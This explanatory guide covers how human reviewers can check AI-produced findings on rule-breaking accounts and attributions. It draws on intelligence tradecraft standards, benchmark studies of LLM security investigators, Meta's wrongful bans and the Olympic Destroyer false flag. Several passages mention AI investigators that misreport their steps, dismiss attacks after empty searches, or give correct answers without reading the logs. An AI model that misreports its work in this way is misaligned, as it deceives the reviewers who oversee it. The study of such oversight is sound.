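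The list of queries should come from the system's own log, because a model's description of its work may leave out or misreport a step. CLUE already keeps such a log. The queries not run are harder to list, since an investigator can always think of one more. The team can solve this by writing a short list of required questions, such as whether someone may have stolen the account, for each type of finding. The AI can still choose how to investigate, as CLUE does, but it has to answer the questions or state that it hasn't.

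This field departs from ICD 206, which discourages exhaustive source lists and forbids supplementary references that serve only to show how widely an analyst searched. Such a list would be padding in a report to the president, but a reviewer of an AI's work needs to know which searches were run, because a missing search is often the best place to look for a mistake. Keeping searches in their own field also prevents readers from counting 25 tool calls as 25 pieces of evidence.

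ICD 203 allows analysts to apply the standards in proportion to a product's purpose and deadline, and the form should vary in the same way. A public attribution needs every field completed in full. For a single-account ban, suppose the reviewer has twelve minutes, and spends four reading the form and two checking each record. That leaves time for only four records, so the form should mark the ones the verdict depends on most. The reviewer should choose at least one of the four independently, in case the AI has overlooked an important record.

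### One finding, rewritten

The following finding is invented, but its faults are common ones:

"It is highly likely, with high confidence, that account 4417 belongs to a state-backed network of 12 fake news sites. The operator took evasive steps, and all the sites share infrastructure. We recommend banning the account and naming the operator."

The first sentence combines likelihood with confidence, and "highly likely" is in neither set of approved terms. "Evasive" is a judgment presented as a fact. "Share infrastructure" could mean one private server or one of the world's largest hosting companies. No record supports "state-backed", and a single recommendation covers both a ban and a public accusation. Completing the form produces a different finding:

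- Claims and likelihood: Account 4417 almost certainly supplied articles to 11 news sites. It very likely broke the rule against fake news outlets. A twelfth site is unlikely to belong to the network. There is no judgment on who runs the sites. Proposed action: ban the account.
- Records: The request log contains 312 requests for articles (R1–R312). Saved copies of the 11 sites contain 290 of the resulting texts (P1–P290). Those sites share one deployment identifier (H1). The twelfth, a local newspaper, uses the same hosting company under a different identifier (H2) and published none of the texts.
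- Searches: Queries for the 14 reporters named in the bylines found no trace of them (Q1–Q14). The AI did not query the account's login history, which is a required search.
- Tool: The log entry for this session gives the model version and full instructions (T1).
- Assumptions: The account's owner made the requests. If someone stole the owner's API key, the company should replace the key and not ban the owner.
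- Rival explanation: A news agency may be selling the same copy to 11 real clients and hosting their sites. That would explain the shared text and identifier, but not the untraceable reporters.
- Confidence: Confidence in the verdict on the rule is moderate. The log and the saved pages agree, but nobody has ruled out a stolen key.
- What would change the judgment: A login from a new device shortly before the first request, or evidence that the reporters exist.

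The new version no longer includes the local newspaper in the network, and the reviewer knows to open the missing login history first, because it may take only a minute to find and could reverse the recommendation. The new version also needs only the short check for a single-account ban. A proposal to name the operator would have required an eight-hour check.

### Whether AI can meet the standards, and who owns the analysis

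During a fellowship at Harvard, Gerald McMahon, a senior US intelligence analyst, worked out what a generative AI tool would need to do to meet the standards on assumptions and alternatives (*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, 2024). The tool would have to cite original documents so that an analyst could recreate the result, quote exactly, and describe events without adding meaning to them.

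His example is a surveillance report on a suspected spy who drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over. A tool that reports only that the suspect drove "evasively" has replaced three facts with a judgment. It should give the facts, then say they may indicate an attempt to escape surveillance, and cite a source on what such attempts look like. If a later report establishes that somebody else was driving, the tool should revise everything that depended on the driver's identity. It must also explain why each alternative is less persuasive than the main judgment.

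McMahon concluded that AI tools "may well be able to meet these standards". He proposed an experiment to find out but reported no results, so his paper specifies what a tool should do without showing that any tool does it. A reviewer can easily check some of what he asked for, such as exact quotation, but will find it much harder to judge whether a rival explanation is the best available, because that requires thinking of other rival explanations.

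He insisted more firmly that the human analyst must remain responsible for the assessment and answer for it to decision-makers. He worried that people would find it increasingly hard to separate the AI's suggestions from their own thinking, and cited studies in which some office workers let an AI's judgment replace their own. He therefore proposed adding a passage to ICD 203 saying that analysts using generative AI "must rely on their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. The passage would apply only to judgments, because analysts often can't know whether AI has sorted or processed the data they search. ODNI's current text contains no such passage.

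Making reviewers responsible for a finding does not give them time to check it. An analyst who spends weeks on an assessment can form an independent view, but a reviewer with 12 minutes can at best confirm that four records support what the AI wrote. The example team could have reviewers sign each claim separately, so that a signature covers only what that person has checked. In the rewritten finding, a reviewer might sign the claim that account 4417 supplied the articles but send back the verdict on the rule until someone has read the login history.

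### Confidence without a definition

ICD 203 has never defined high, moderate and low confidence. A National Intelligence University paper from 2019, which ODNI released in 2024, describes the problems this has caused. The 2002 assessment of Iraq's weapons gave confidence levels without explaining them. The 2007 directive then required analysts to state their confidence, and the agencies wrote their own criteria. All the agencies gave most weight to the quality of sources, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception.

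After senior readers complained, the office's deputy director for integration ordered certain products in 2013 to state likelihood and confidence separately. That order became the one-sentence rule in the 2015 directive, but agencies were still issuing new guidance in late 2018, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The paper argues that the problem may lie in the idea of separating the two measures, because the same evidence determines both. In its example, an analyst has "low confidence" that an invented country will "almost certainly" invade its neighbour tomorrow. The paper calls this nonsensical, since weak evidence can't justify near certainty.

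Likelihood terms have critics too. One practitioner wrote in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he had written or edited used the ICD 203 framework, which he called restrictive and cumbersome. Analysts still write "likely" and "unlikely", but readers can't tell what the words mean unless they know whether the analyst had the official percentages in mind.

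A single company can settle both matters for its own staff. Software can reject any likelihood term that isn't in the table. For confidence, the example team might reserve "high" for claims that rest on at least two independent records that the suspect could not have faked, and only after all required searches are done. "Low" would apply to claims that rest on one record or on the suspect's own words, and "moderate" to everything in between. These thresholds are arbitrary, but two reviewers can apply them and get the same answer. Outsiders would still need the definitions, so the company should print them in any report it publishes.

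### How consistently people score the standards

ODNI also uses the standards to grade finished reports, which works only if different graders reach similar scores. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested this with 15 people who held or were studying for research degrees in the humanities and had marked essays before. After two hours of training, the participants spent four days scoring the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using eight of the nine criteria in ODNI's rating scale.

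The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as more of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the reports. It was 0.37 for a single rater, which counts as poor. Averaging scores raised it to 0.61 with three raters and 0.90 with all 15. Raters interpreted the criterion on visual material very differently, and dropping it raised the three-rater figure to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of raters would have.

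The raters were new to intelligence work, and experienced officials might agree more. But real cases are messier than these self-contained problems. Tim van Gelder, a member of the same research group, says ODNI's own procedure already has two raters agree on a score and a third check it. He concludes that outsiders don't know how reliable the method is on real reports.

The example team doesn't have time for three readers on every finding, since its short checks would then cover only 66 findings instead of 200. It could use three for its five weekly attributions, where three people working separately for 2 hours 40 minutes each would use the same eight hours. For the other findings, the form relies less on grading. Two reviewers should rarely differ on whether a record opens, whether a quotation matches or whether the AI ran a required search, because these are yes-or-no questions. But nobody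 has tested this form, and judging a rival explanation still takes the kind of discretion on which the raters disagreed. The team could test the form by giving two reviewers the same 50 findings and comparing their answers.

Van Gelder's criticisms of the rating scale also suggest how reviewers should use the form. If graders add up points, a report with terrible logic can still score well because of its charts and sourcing. Minimum requirements avoid that, so one unsupported claim should be enough to send a finding back. He also notes that confirming every virtue of a report can take as much work as writing it, while a capable reader may find a serious fault quickly. In a short check, reviewers should therefore look for the fault that would overturn the verdict.

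### Well-formed findings that are wrong

The raters in Melbourne complained of "box-ticking". The scale rewarded reports for having a section on assumptions, regardless of its quality, and one report scored highly without addressing the question. No part of the score depended on whether the report turned out to be right. Even the criterion called "makes accurate judgments and assessments" graded only whether the judgments were "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned".

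Marcoci and colleagues acknowledge that raters can agree without measuring good reasoning, and that even good reasoning can lead to a wrong answer. In a second study that van Gelder describes, scores on the scale broadly matched assessments that the research group's own experts made using a different method. This is modest evidence that the scale captures quality of reasoning, but it does not show whether reports that follow the standards are more often correct.

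Official approval doesn't guarantee that a report meets the standards either. The CIA (2026) announced in February that it was retracting or substantially revising 19 reports from the past decade because they fell short of the tradecraft standards and were not politically independent. An outside advisory board had identified them among hundreds of finished reports, and an internal review agreed. Either 19 substandard reports had passed as finished work, or the later reviewers misapplied the standards.

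AI makes a well-written finding weaker evidence of careful analysis. An analyst who writes a convincing paragraph about a rival explanation has usually had to think about that explanation, but a language model can produce such a paragraph for any conclusion in seconds. In *Judgment Under tempo*, Edmondson argues that in intelligence work generally, digital platforms that reward speed and legibility can make deeper understanding harder to sustain, often without causing any immediate error. Reviewers face the same pressure when they have 1,470 neatly completed forms to check.

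The form can't solve this problem, though it can make some mistakes easier to find. For account 4417, every identifier could lead to a real record and every quotation could match, but the ban would still punish an innocent customer if someone had stolen the key. Evidence of the theft would be in the login history, which the AI never opened.

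## Checking whether an account was judged correctly

Before opening a finding like the one on account 4417, a reviewer should know how often findings of that kind are right. That depends on the model's accuracy and the base rate, which is the share of examined accounts that break the rules. When offenders are rare, even a fairly accurate model can flag more innocent customers than guilty ones.

### Why most flagged accounts may be innocent

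Suppose the example team's AI screens 100,000 accounts a week, and 500 of them break the rules, a base rate of 0.5%. The model catches 95% of the offenders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

| | Break the rules | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 475 | 995 | 1,470 |
| Dismissed | 25 | 98,505 | 98,530 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The flagged accounts are the team's 1,470 weekly findings, and only about a third of them are right. In general, if b is the base rate, r the share of offenders the model catches and f the share of innocent customers it wrongly flags:

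share of findings that are right = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

With the same model, 83% of findings would be right at a base rate of 5%, but fewer than one in twenty would be at 0.05%. A team that measures accuracy on accounts reported by another company, where offenders are common, therefore can't expect the same accuracy when it screens all its customers.

The earlier estimate that 5% of findings are wrong now looks too low. For it to hold here, the model could wrongly flag only 25 of the 99,500 innocent customers, or about one in 4,000. If it wrongly flags 1% of them and the errors fall evenly across the tiers, about 829 of the 1,225 findings that nobody checks concern innocent people. The team could use the flags as leads, but it could not defend banning everyone flagged.

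A second check helps a lot if it uses different evidence. If it confirms 90% of the real offenders and clears 90% of the innocent, about 428 true findings and 100 false ones remain, so 81% are right. But it also wrongly clears about 47 offenders that the first check caught. The gain shrinks if both checks tend to make the same mistakes, as they may when one model reads the same messages twice.

Outsiders can rarely do this calculation for a real company from published figures. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but it chose them because it had enough detail about what they did. No one can tell from such a selection how many bans were mistaken or how many offenders the company missed.

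### How AI investigators missed attacks

Security alerts are easier to study because researchers can replay an attack when they already know which events belong to it. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) did this with a benchmark called ALERT-BENCH. They loaded four days of recorded logs into a searchable security database. An AI investigator started each case with only the alert, decided what else to search for, and then either escalated the alert to a human analyst or dismissed it.

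The test used 1,247 alerts, of which 225, or 18%, came from an attack. The researchers ran the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, in five ways:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and decides in one pass.
- ReAct uses each result to choose the next search, up to five times.
- Self-Consistency runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote.
- Self-Refine investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision.
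- Chain-of-Verification writes checking questions about its decision, answers them and then revises.

Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, did best but still dismissed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%). Self-Consistency dismissed 54.2%. Chain-of-Verification dismissed 70.2%, although it processed more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt.

The transcripts show that the investigators often treated an empty search as proof that an alert was harmless. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Four of the five methods dismissed at least 88% of attacks after finding nothing. Across all five, 1,148 dismissals followed searches that returned no records, and 211 of those alerts were attacks. That is 18%, the same share as in the whole sample, so the empty searches gave practically no evidence either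 way. However, the investigators did have records to read in about two-thirds of the 602 attacks they missed.

Asking the model to review its own work made its decisions less accurate. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones, mostly by escalating harmless alerts that the model had correctly dismissed. In 74 of these 95 reversals, the model retrieved no new records and only reinterpreted what it had already read. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 wrong decisions but reversed 132 correct ones. With this method, the model tended to dismiss genuine attacks it had correctly identified.

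The investigators also did not search harder before dismissing an alert, although a wrong dismissal is harder to catch than a wrong escalation. The number of searches before a dismissal was within about 25% of the number before an escalation, and four of the five methods had found fewer records when they dismissed an alert than when they escalated one.

Two-thirds of security teams in a SANS survey that Fuchs cites could not keep pace with their alerts. For them, a tool that misses 40% of attacks could still be better than nothing. But marking an alert "dismissed" suggests that someone has looked into it, which leaving it unread does not.

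### Adding a challenger and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA to address these faults. It divides the work among three roles played by language models and one piece of ordinary software:

1. The Strategist decides what to look for and sends requests to the Executor, the software that runs the searches. The Executor records each result in a ledger that nobody can overwrite, and it distinguishes a search that found nothing from a search that failed.
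2. After at most five searches, the Strategist must commit to a verdict and cite the entries that support it.
3. The Adversary reads the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for unsupported claims, contrary evidence and gaps.
4. The Judge weighs both sides. It either decides or asks for another round of searches, up to a limit of three rounds.

The Judge may escalate an alert only on concrete evidence of an attack. To dismiss one, it needs a positive innocent explanation or a search thorough enough to justify closing the case.

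On the same 1,247 alerts, again with GPT-4.1, AIDA missed 7 attacks, or 3.1% of them. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the earlier methods, and about 95% of those escalations were correct. It made about twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one. Each alert took around 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents, so screening 100,000 cases a week would cost roughly $11,000.

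The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times and was right every time. But all 31 cases were harmless alerts that the Strategist had wanted to escalate, so the Judge's reversals saved no attacks. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the Strategist alone missed four, exactly as many as the full system. Most of the improvement in catching attacks therefore probably came from the Strategist's instructions and the way the system recorded evidence. Those instructions described dismissal as the higher-stakes decision, told the Strategist to try other search terms after an empty result, and warned that the alert's own text might be the only sign of an attack. The separate Judge did reduce false alarms, but the test was too small to establish whether the Adversary added anything. (Other evidence on AI checkers is more mixed.)

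The attack alerts were also very alike. Two detection rules, both triggered by web server errors while the attacker was probing the server, produced 220 of the 225, and neither produced any harmless alerts in the sample. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have missed only five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, which is better than AIDA did. AIDA's results on a sample this easy to sort are weak evidence of how it would handle a varied one, even though writing the filter would require knowing the answers and it would be useless against a different attack. AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts from the two rarest phases of the attack, but five cases are too few to support a conclusion.

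Attacks were also far more common in the sample than offenders are among the example team's customers. AIDA wrongly escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. If it caught the same share of offenders and wrongly flagged the same share of harmless accounts among the team's 100,000 accounts, it would produce about 484 true findings and 1,168 false ones, so only 29% of its findings would be correct.

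The researchers also tried AIDA on a second scenario with different attacks, where 20 of 337 alerts came from the attacker. AIDA caught 19 of them and raised two false alarms. In the case it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs, so it found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge agreed with the Strategist's verdict because they had the same incomplete evidence. Both scenarios come from one family of research datasets, and neither involves a company judging its own customers.

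Results also varied greatly by model. With AIDA's instructions, a small Llama model missed 91% of attacks, while Gemma 4 missed none, but more than a third of its escalations were false alarms. Qwen3.5, with only 9 billion parameters, made the same number of errors of each type as GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better. A team therefore can't infer much about its own system from the exact error rates, but it can look for the same faults in its transcripts, whichever model it uses.

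A broader test would vary the attacks more. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) includes 25 laboratory scenarios, five of which contain only harmless activity, and tests whether models can tell real attacks from false alarms and trace what an intruder did.

### What tools and prompts change

A model can judge only what it has seen, and sometimes the records matter more than the choice of model. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) tested this at the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*. They gave four models an alert reading only "Suspicious behaviour" and an overview of the network logs. In one condition, the model gave a verdict from that information alone. In the other, it first chose from a menu of prepared database queries, searched the text logs for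 keywords and summarised the results. Each model ran each condition 100 times on attack logs and 100 times on logs from a quiet period.

Without the queries, the models identified the attack in none of the 400 runs on the attack logs. With the queries, they identified it in 370 runs (93%) and classified the activity as benign in only 7. Eilertsen and colleagues write that the models without queries had wrongly classified the attack as benign, but their figures show that 264 of the 400 answers were "uncertain". The difference matters because a team can send uncertain cases to an analyst but may never look again at cases marked benign.

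The models also responded differently to the same instructions. On the quiet logs, Claude 3 Haiku correctly answered "benign" in 89 of 100 runs, while GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" every time. GPT-5-mini had also recognised the attack every time, so it made no outright mistakes, but it would have left an analyst to resolve every harmless case. Across all four models, 43% of the 400 runs on quiet logs ended in "uncertain" and only two ended in a false accusation.

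These were small, inexpensive models, and the researchers had invented the alert. All hundred runs used the same case, so they show how consistently a model answers but little about how well it would handle different attacks. The results are still good evidence against asking a model for a verdict based on a summary. *From Alert to Evidence* (Blackard, 2026), a SANS study of AI agents in forensic triage, starts from the same concern, that many AI tools can summarise an alert but an investigation usually needs more than a static summary.

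### The wrongful bans at Meta

The main danger in alert triage is missing an attack. When a company judges customers, it can also do serious harm by acting on a wrong judgment. AIDA's rule of escalating when in doubt is sensible if a person then reviews the case, but it would be dangerous if escalation led straight to a ban.

In 2025, Instagram and Facebook users around the world complained that Meta had banned them by mistake. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that more than 500 people contacted the broadcaster and over 36,000 signed a petition. Many said Meta had accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. A 21-year-old woman in Texas, whom the BBC calls Lucia, wondered whether a photo of herself and an adult friend in bikini tops had triggered the system. Meta never told her which post led to the ban. It restored her account about seven hours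 after the BBC raised the case with its press office, but did not explain why.

A former teacher in London, "Ryan", lost his account in May over the same accusation and spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that a human moderator reviewed the case in June and upheld the ban. At the end of July, Instagram restored the account and apologised, saying it had "got this wrong". Hours after the BBC asked about the case, Meta banned him again. The human check was evidently not enough, though the BBC doesn't describe what evidence the moderator saw.

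Meta admitted wrongly banning some Facebook Groups but denied a wider problem. It often reversed bans when the BBC raised them, but did not comment on the individual cases or on the claim that AI was deciding both bans and appeals. In July 2025 it announced "aggressive action" on accounts that broke its rules, including removing 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children.

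Complaints can't establish how often Meta was wrong, because they come from people who feel wronged, some of whom may have broken the rules. Even with a 1% error rate, Meta would have removed 6,350 of the 635,000 accounts by mistake.

The company has since given AI more of the work. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026), which draws on reporting by the New York Times, describes new complaints and another petition with more than 60,000 signatures. Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent identity documents and complained to a federal agency, but got no result until the Times intervened.

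Meta replied that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also pointed out that its older tools had banned the five accounts the Times asked about. If the new tools do make fewer mistakes, returning all the work to people would raise the error rate. But the 13% figure doesn't show how many mistakes people made. If human staff had wrongly flagged 995 of the example team's customers each week, a 13% reduction would still leave 866 wrongly flagged.

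*Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) cites Financial Times figures showing that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June 2026. On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Meta's spokesman first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said that security systems had detected a Claude tool reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts, and that automated protections had wrongly acted on this activity.

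During Brazil's presidential election the same month, Meta told the electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Ordinary users have no such promise. In June, the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) upheld Meta's permanent ban on an account that had threatened a journalist, yet still raised due process concerns about how the company disables accounts. (The board reviews Meta's moderation decisions.)

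Sorting findings by the number of accounts affected works poorly in these cases. A ban for alleged child exploitation affects one account, so the example team's table would give it at most a twelve-minute check. But the accusation itself can do lasting harm, and Ryan feared that the police would come to his door. The team should move these bans up to the referral tier, where every case gets 90 minutes.

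### Checking a flagged account step by step

For an ordinary single-account ban, the reviewer has time for four two-minute steps after reading the form. In an invented case, account 2086, the AI concluded that the customer had a model write 40 emails imitating a bank's security notices, probably to steal passwords. The AI searched for evidence that the customer had permission to run a security test and found none.

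**The reviewer opens the cited records** and reads the requests themselves, including the messages before and after the quoted lines. Here the log does contain 40 emails, but all are addressed to employees of the bank they imitate. An accurate record can also mean less than the AI suggests. In the Norwegian study, a model cited 286 failed logins from "a single IP address", 127.0.0.1, as a sign of attack. Every computer uses that address for itself, so it did not reveal where the attempts had come from. The reviewer should also confirm in the system's log that the AI retrieved the record. In a talk description, SANS warns that the most advanced agents sometimes return correct answers in tests "without ever touching the logs".

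The reviewer reruns the **decisive query**, the search whose result would change the verdict if it came out differently. For account 2086, that is the search for evidence of permission. The AI searched the past seven days of messages for the words "authorised" and "penetration test". The reviewer extends the search to 90 days, adds the bank's name and finds a conversation from the previous month about planning a "staff awareness exercise". If the wider search had also found nothing, the reviewer could have tested it by searching for something known to be there, such as a phrase from one of the 40 emails. If the search missed that phrase, it would be broken, and its empty result would not be evidence that permission was missing.

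**The reviewer looks for what the AI did not search.** The form lists required searches that the AI skipped, and the reviewer runs the one most likely to overturn the verdict. The reviewer can also ask whether the AI pursued the right lead. In the attack AIDA missed in its second scenario, a search for the sender's other requests would probably have found the rest of the sweep. For account 2086, the reviewer checks the login history and finds the same device and location as in previous months, which makes a stolen account less likely.

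**Seek an innocent explanation.** The reviewer picks the most plausible one and looks for a record that would tell it apart from guilt:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Security researcher or tester | The organisation being tested confirms the work | Targets include organisations that never agreed |
| Student | The requests match a course exercise and a practice system | The same commands run against live systems |
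| Stolen account or key | New device, location or type of use just before the activity | Same device and habits before and after |
| Ordinary automation | A known tool reads or posts on a regular schedule | The tool sends deceptive messages or hides its identity |

Reviewers can't rely on a customer's word alone, since offenders also claim to be researchers or students. For account 2086, someone should ask the bank whether it commissioned the exercise, using contact details from the bank's website rather than from the customer. That takes longer than two minutes, so the reviewer marks the finding unresolved and sends it for a longer check.

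How the system handles unresolved findings matters as much as the review steps. If it bans every account that a reviewer has not cleared within twelve minutes, innocent customers with complicated explanations will suffer most. When the suspected harm is serious, it would be fairer to suspend the account provisionally and let the customer reply.

The steps address faults that researchers and journalists have documented, but it is unclear how much they would help a human reviewer. Tsegai and colleagues tested only AI systems and did not determine how much time analysts would save by reading such a ledger or how often they would overrule it.

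### Checking the accounts the AI dismissed

That procedure always starts with a flag. The example team's AI dismissed 25 offenders each week among 98,530 closed cases, or about one in every 3,900. Even if the team spent all 10 of its weekly audit hours on randomly chosen dismissals, at 12 minutes each, it could check only 50 and would have about one chance in 80 of finding an offender.

The team can improve its chances by making the AI give a reason for every dismissal. The reason might be an innocent explanation with a record to support it, or a completed list of required searches that turned up nothing suspicious. "No records found" should not be enough to close a case. In ALERT-BENCH, 18% of all investigations ended in a dismissal after every search returned nothing. A similar share of the team's cases would be about 18,000 a week, too many for people to read. The system would first have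 to repeat those searches with wider date ranges and other identifiers, then pass on only the cases that still looked suspicious.

Disagreement between investigations is another good guide to which accounts reviewers should check. In ALERT-BENCH, all five methods dismissed 905 of the alerts, and 26 of those (3%) were attacks. The methods disagreed on 310 alerts, and 167 of those (54%) were attacks. The example team could therefore run a second investigation, with different instructions, on some of its dismissed accounts and send reviewers the ones where the two disagree. Far fewer than 54% of these would be real offenders, because offenders are much rarer among the team's customers than attacks are among the benchmark's alerts, but each check would still be far more likely to find an offender than a check chosen at random.

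## Checking who is said to be behind an operation

Once a reviewer has confirmed that an account broke the rules, the company may want to say who ran it. The example team has eight hours to check each public attribution. It needs that much time partly because some operators plant evidence to implicate others.

### Same operator, named group, sponsoring state

The narrowest attribution links two pieces of activity to one operator, for example by concluding that the same team ran two sets of accounts. A broader one identifies the operator as a group that researchers already track, such as Lazarus, which the US government ties to North Korea. The broadest holds a state responsible for ordering or paying for the operation.

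Investigators may know which country the operators work in without knowing which group they belong to, and those operators may not work for its government.

In their influential *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), the cyber conflict scholars Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argue that attribution is a matter of degree, not a problem investigators either solve or fail to solve. The result depends on the investigators' time and skill and on the attacker's mistakes. Rid and Buchanan divide the work into three layers: how the attack worked (tactical), what kind of operation it was (operational), and who was responsible and why (strategic). Analysts move back and forth between the layers, so technicians may return to the logs to help answer a question about motive. Rid and Buchanan also argue that no purely technical routine can automate the whole process.

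Six kinds of clue come up most often:

| Clue | What it can support | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as servers and domains | Two operations share an operator | Unrelated customers rent from the same hosts, and attackers take over other people's servers |
| Tools and techniques | The operator resembles a known group | Others buy, steal or copy them |
| Language | The operators' background | Several countries share a language, and AI can write in most of them |
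| Working hours | A time zone | China shares its time zone with Taiwan, Singapore and the Philippines |
| Targets | Who might benefit | Contractors serve several clients, and a beneficiary may know nothing |
| Slips, such as a real name or a document footer | A person or an institution | Someone can plant them |

Tools and techniques are less distinctive than they look. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025), in *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, examined two public catalogues of hacking groups: ATT&CK, run by the US non-profit MITRE, and the larger Malpedia. Only 52 of the 152 groups in ATT&CK (34%) had used a technique that no other listed group had, while 72 had sent malicious email attachments. Software set apart 73% of the groups in ATT&CK but only 24% of the 800 in Malpedia, because researchers write mostly about famous groups and the profiles of the rest are thin. Even with both catalogues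 combined and more data added, 64% of groups had no distinctive behaviour. A behaviour may also look unique only because nobody has yet reported another group using it.

Slips can be much more specific. Anthropic found three Iranian influence operations whose users hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers but repeatedly told Claude their locations, institutions and roles. Their documents also carried official footers. Someone trying to frame those institutions could have typed the same things, so it matters that Anthropic also checked the people's roles against public sources.

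An operation's targets are often ambiguous evidence of who is behind it. Anthropic also describes Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha, who probed foreign government networks and collected material on military doctrine. That activity fits a state's interests, but the operators also went after more than a dozen Chinese companies. Two of the operators were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a hacking job at a security firm. Anthropic called the activity espionage but did not name a government agency behind it.

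Some companies have written rules for moving from one level to the next. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published its Attribution Framework in 2025. Analysts first group related events into an activity cluster, then may promote it to a temporary threat group and later give it a permanent name. They rate each source's reliability from A to F and each item's credibility from 1 to 6, a system that intelligence services have long used. Unit 42 began reporting on one cluster, CL-STA-0043, in June 2023, promoted it in May 2024 and named it Phantom Taurus, a group it ties to China, in September 2025. To assign the ratings, analysts have to explain why they trust each item, but they still have to work out whether two highly rated items come from the same source.

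### The planted clues in Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, as the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware disrupted the Games' website, the Wi-Fi and the television screens in the press centre. Some spectators could not print their tickets. The malware, which Cisco's Talos research team named Olympic Destroyer, stole passwords, used them to spread through the network and disabled the computers it reached. The organisers restored their systems by the next morning, before anyone had established who was responsible.

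Researchers soon found clues pointing to several different culprits. The part of the program that destroyed files resembled code from Lazarus. The security company Intezer found code fragments that it had previously seen only in the tools of Chinese groups. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, then found what looked like decisive evidence. Many Windows programs contain a "Rich header", a hidden record of the software tools that built them. The header in one Olympic Destroyer file exactly matched the header in a Lazarus program, and Kaspersky found no match in any other file in its collection.

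Kaspersky's researchers had doubts because other details of the attack did not fit Lazarus. One of them, Igor Soumenkov, compared the header with the rest of the file. According to the header, the programmers had used a version of Microsoft's tools from the late 1990s, but the program contained code from a version released in 2010. Someone had copied the header from a Lazarus file into this one. Kaspersky published the discovery in March 2018.

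The discovery removed the best evidence against North Korea but did not identify the real attacker. Michael Matonis, a researcher at the security company FireEye, instead examined the infrastructure behind the attack. He traced malicious documents connected with it to a web domain that hackers had also used against US election systems in 2016. In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over this and other attacks, alleging that they had imitated Lazarus's code. Russia denied involvement, and the case has not come to trial.

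A reviewer who saw only the sentence "the header matches Lazarus exactly" could not have found the forgery. Soumenkov needed the file itself, because he found the forgery by comparing two parts of it that should have agreed but did not. A more careful forger might have made them agree, so passing such a test does not prove that a clue is real. A clue deserves less weight if the attacker could have copied it from a published sample, however exact the match.

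### Twitter's wrong country

Attributions also go wrong without any known deception. In October 2018 Twitter released data on 3,841 accounts that it had connected to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company that posed as ordinary Americans online around the 2016 election. Early in 2019 Yoel Roth, Twitter's head of site integrity, announced that Twitter had misidentified 228 of them, about 6%. After further investigation, it associated them more confidently with Venezuela.

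Twitter had been wrong about who ran the accounts, but after the correction it still regarded them as part of a manipulation campaign. Its brief correction notice did not explain which evidence had misled the company, so outsiders could not tell whether the same mistake affected other accounts.

Researchers had been working with the original data for months by then. Anyone who had used all 3,841 accounts to study Russian propaganda had included posts that probably came from Venezuela. Because the data had been released account by account, Twitter could withdraw the 228 accounts and researchers could repeat their work without them. If Twitter had published only a total and a country, researchers could not have corrected their results.

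### Sophistication as a clue

For years investigators treated custom-built malware or a previously unknown software flaw as a sign of a state attacker, because few others could afford the experts. Anthropic now writes that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. In one of its cases, a single French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to help exploit an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. The hacktivist tracked 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. Unrelated attackers who use public attack frameworks such as PentAGI also work in similar ways, so a resemblance in method is weaker evidence too.

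How strongly a clue favors one explanation over another depends on how much more often it appears under the first. Suppose 60% of state operations used custom malware but only 5% of criminal ones did. Finding custom malware would then multiply the odds that a state was responsible, rather than a criminal group, by 12. If AI helped criminals build such malware and the share of their operations using it rose to 40%, finding it would multiply the odds by only 1.5.

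Those percentages are invented, and Anthropic has not measured the real ones. It chose its cases because they were notable and compared them with its own experience of earlier attacks, so they show that some individuals can now do such work, but not how many do. The cases are still enough to rule out reasoning such as "the attack was advanced, so a government was probably behind it", and a government could also be behind a crude attack.

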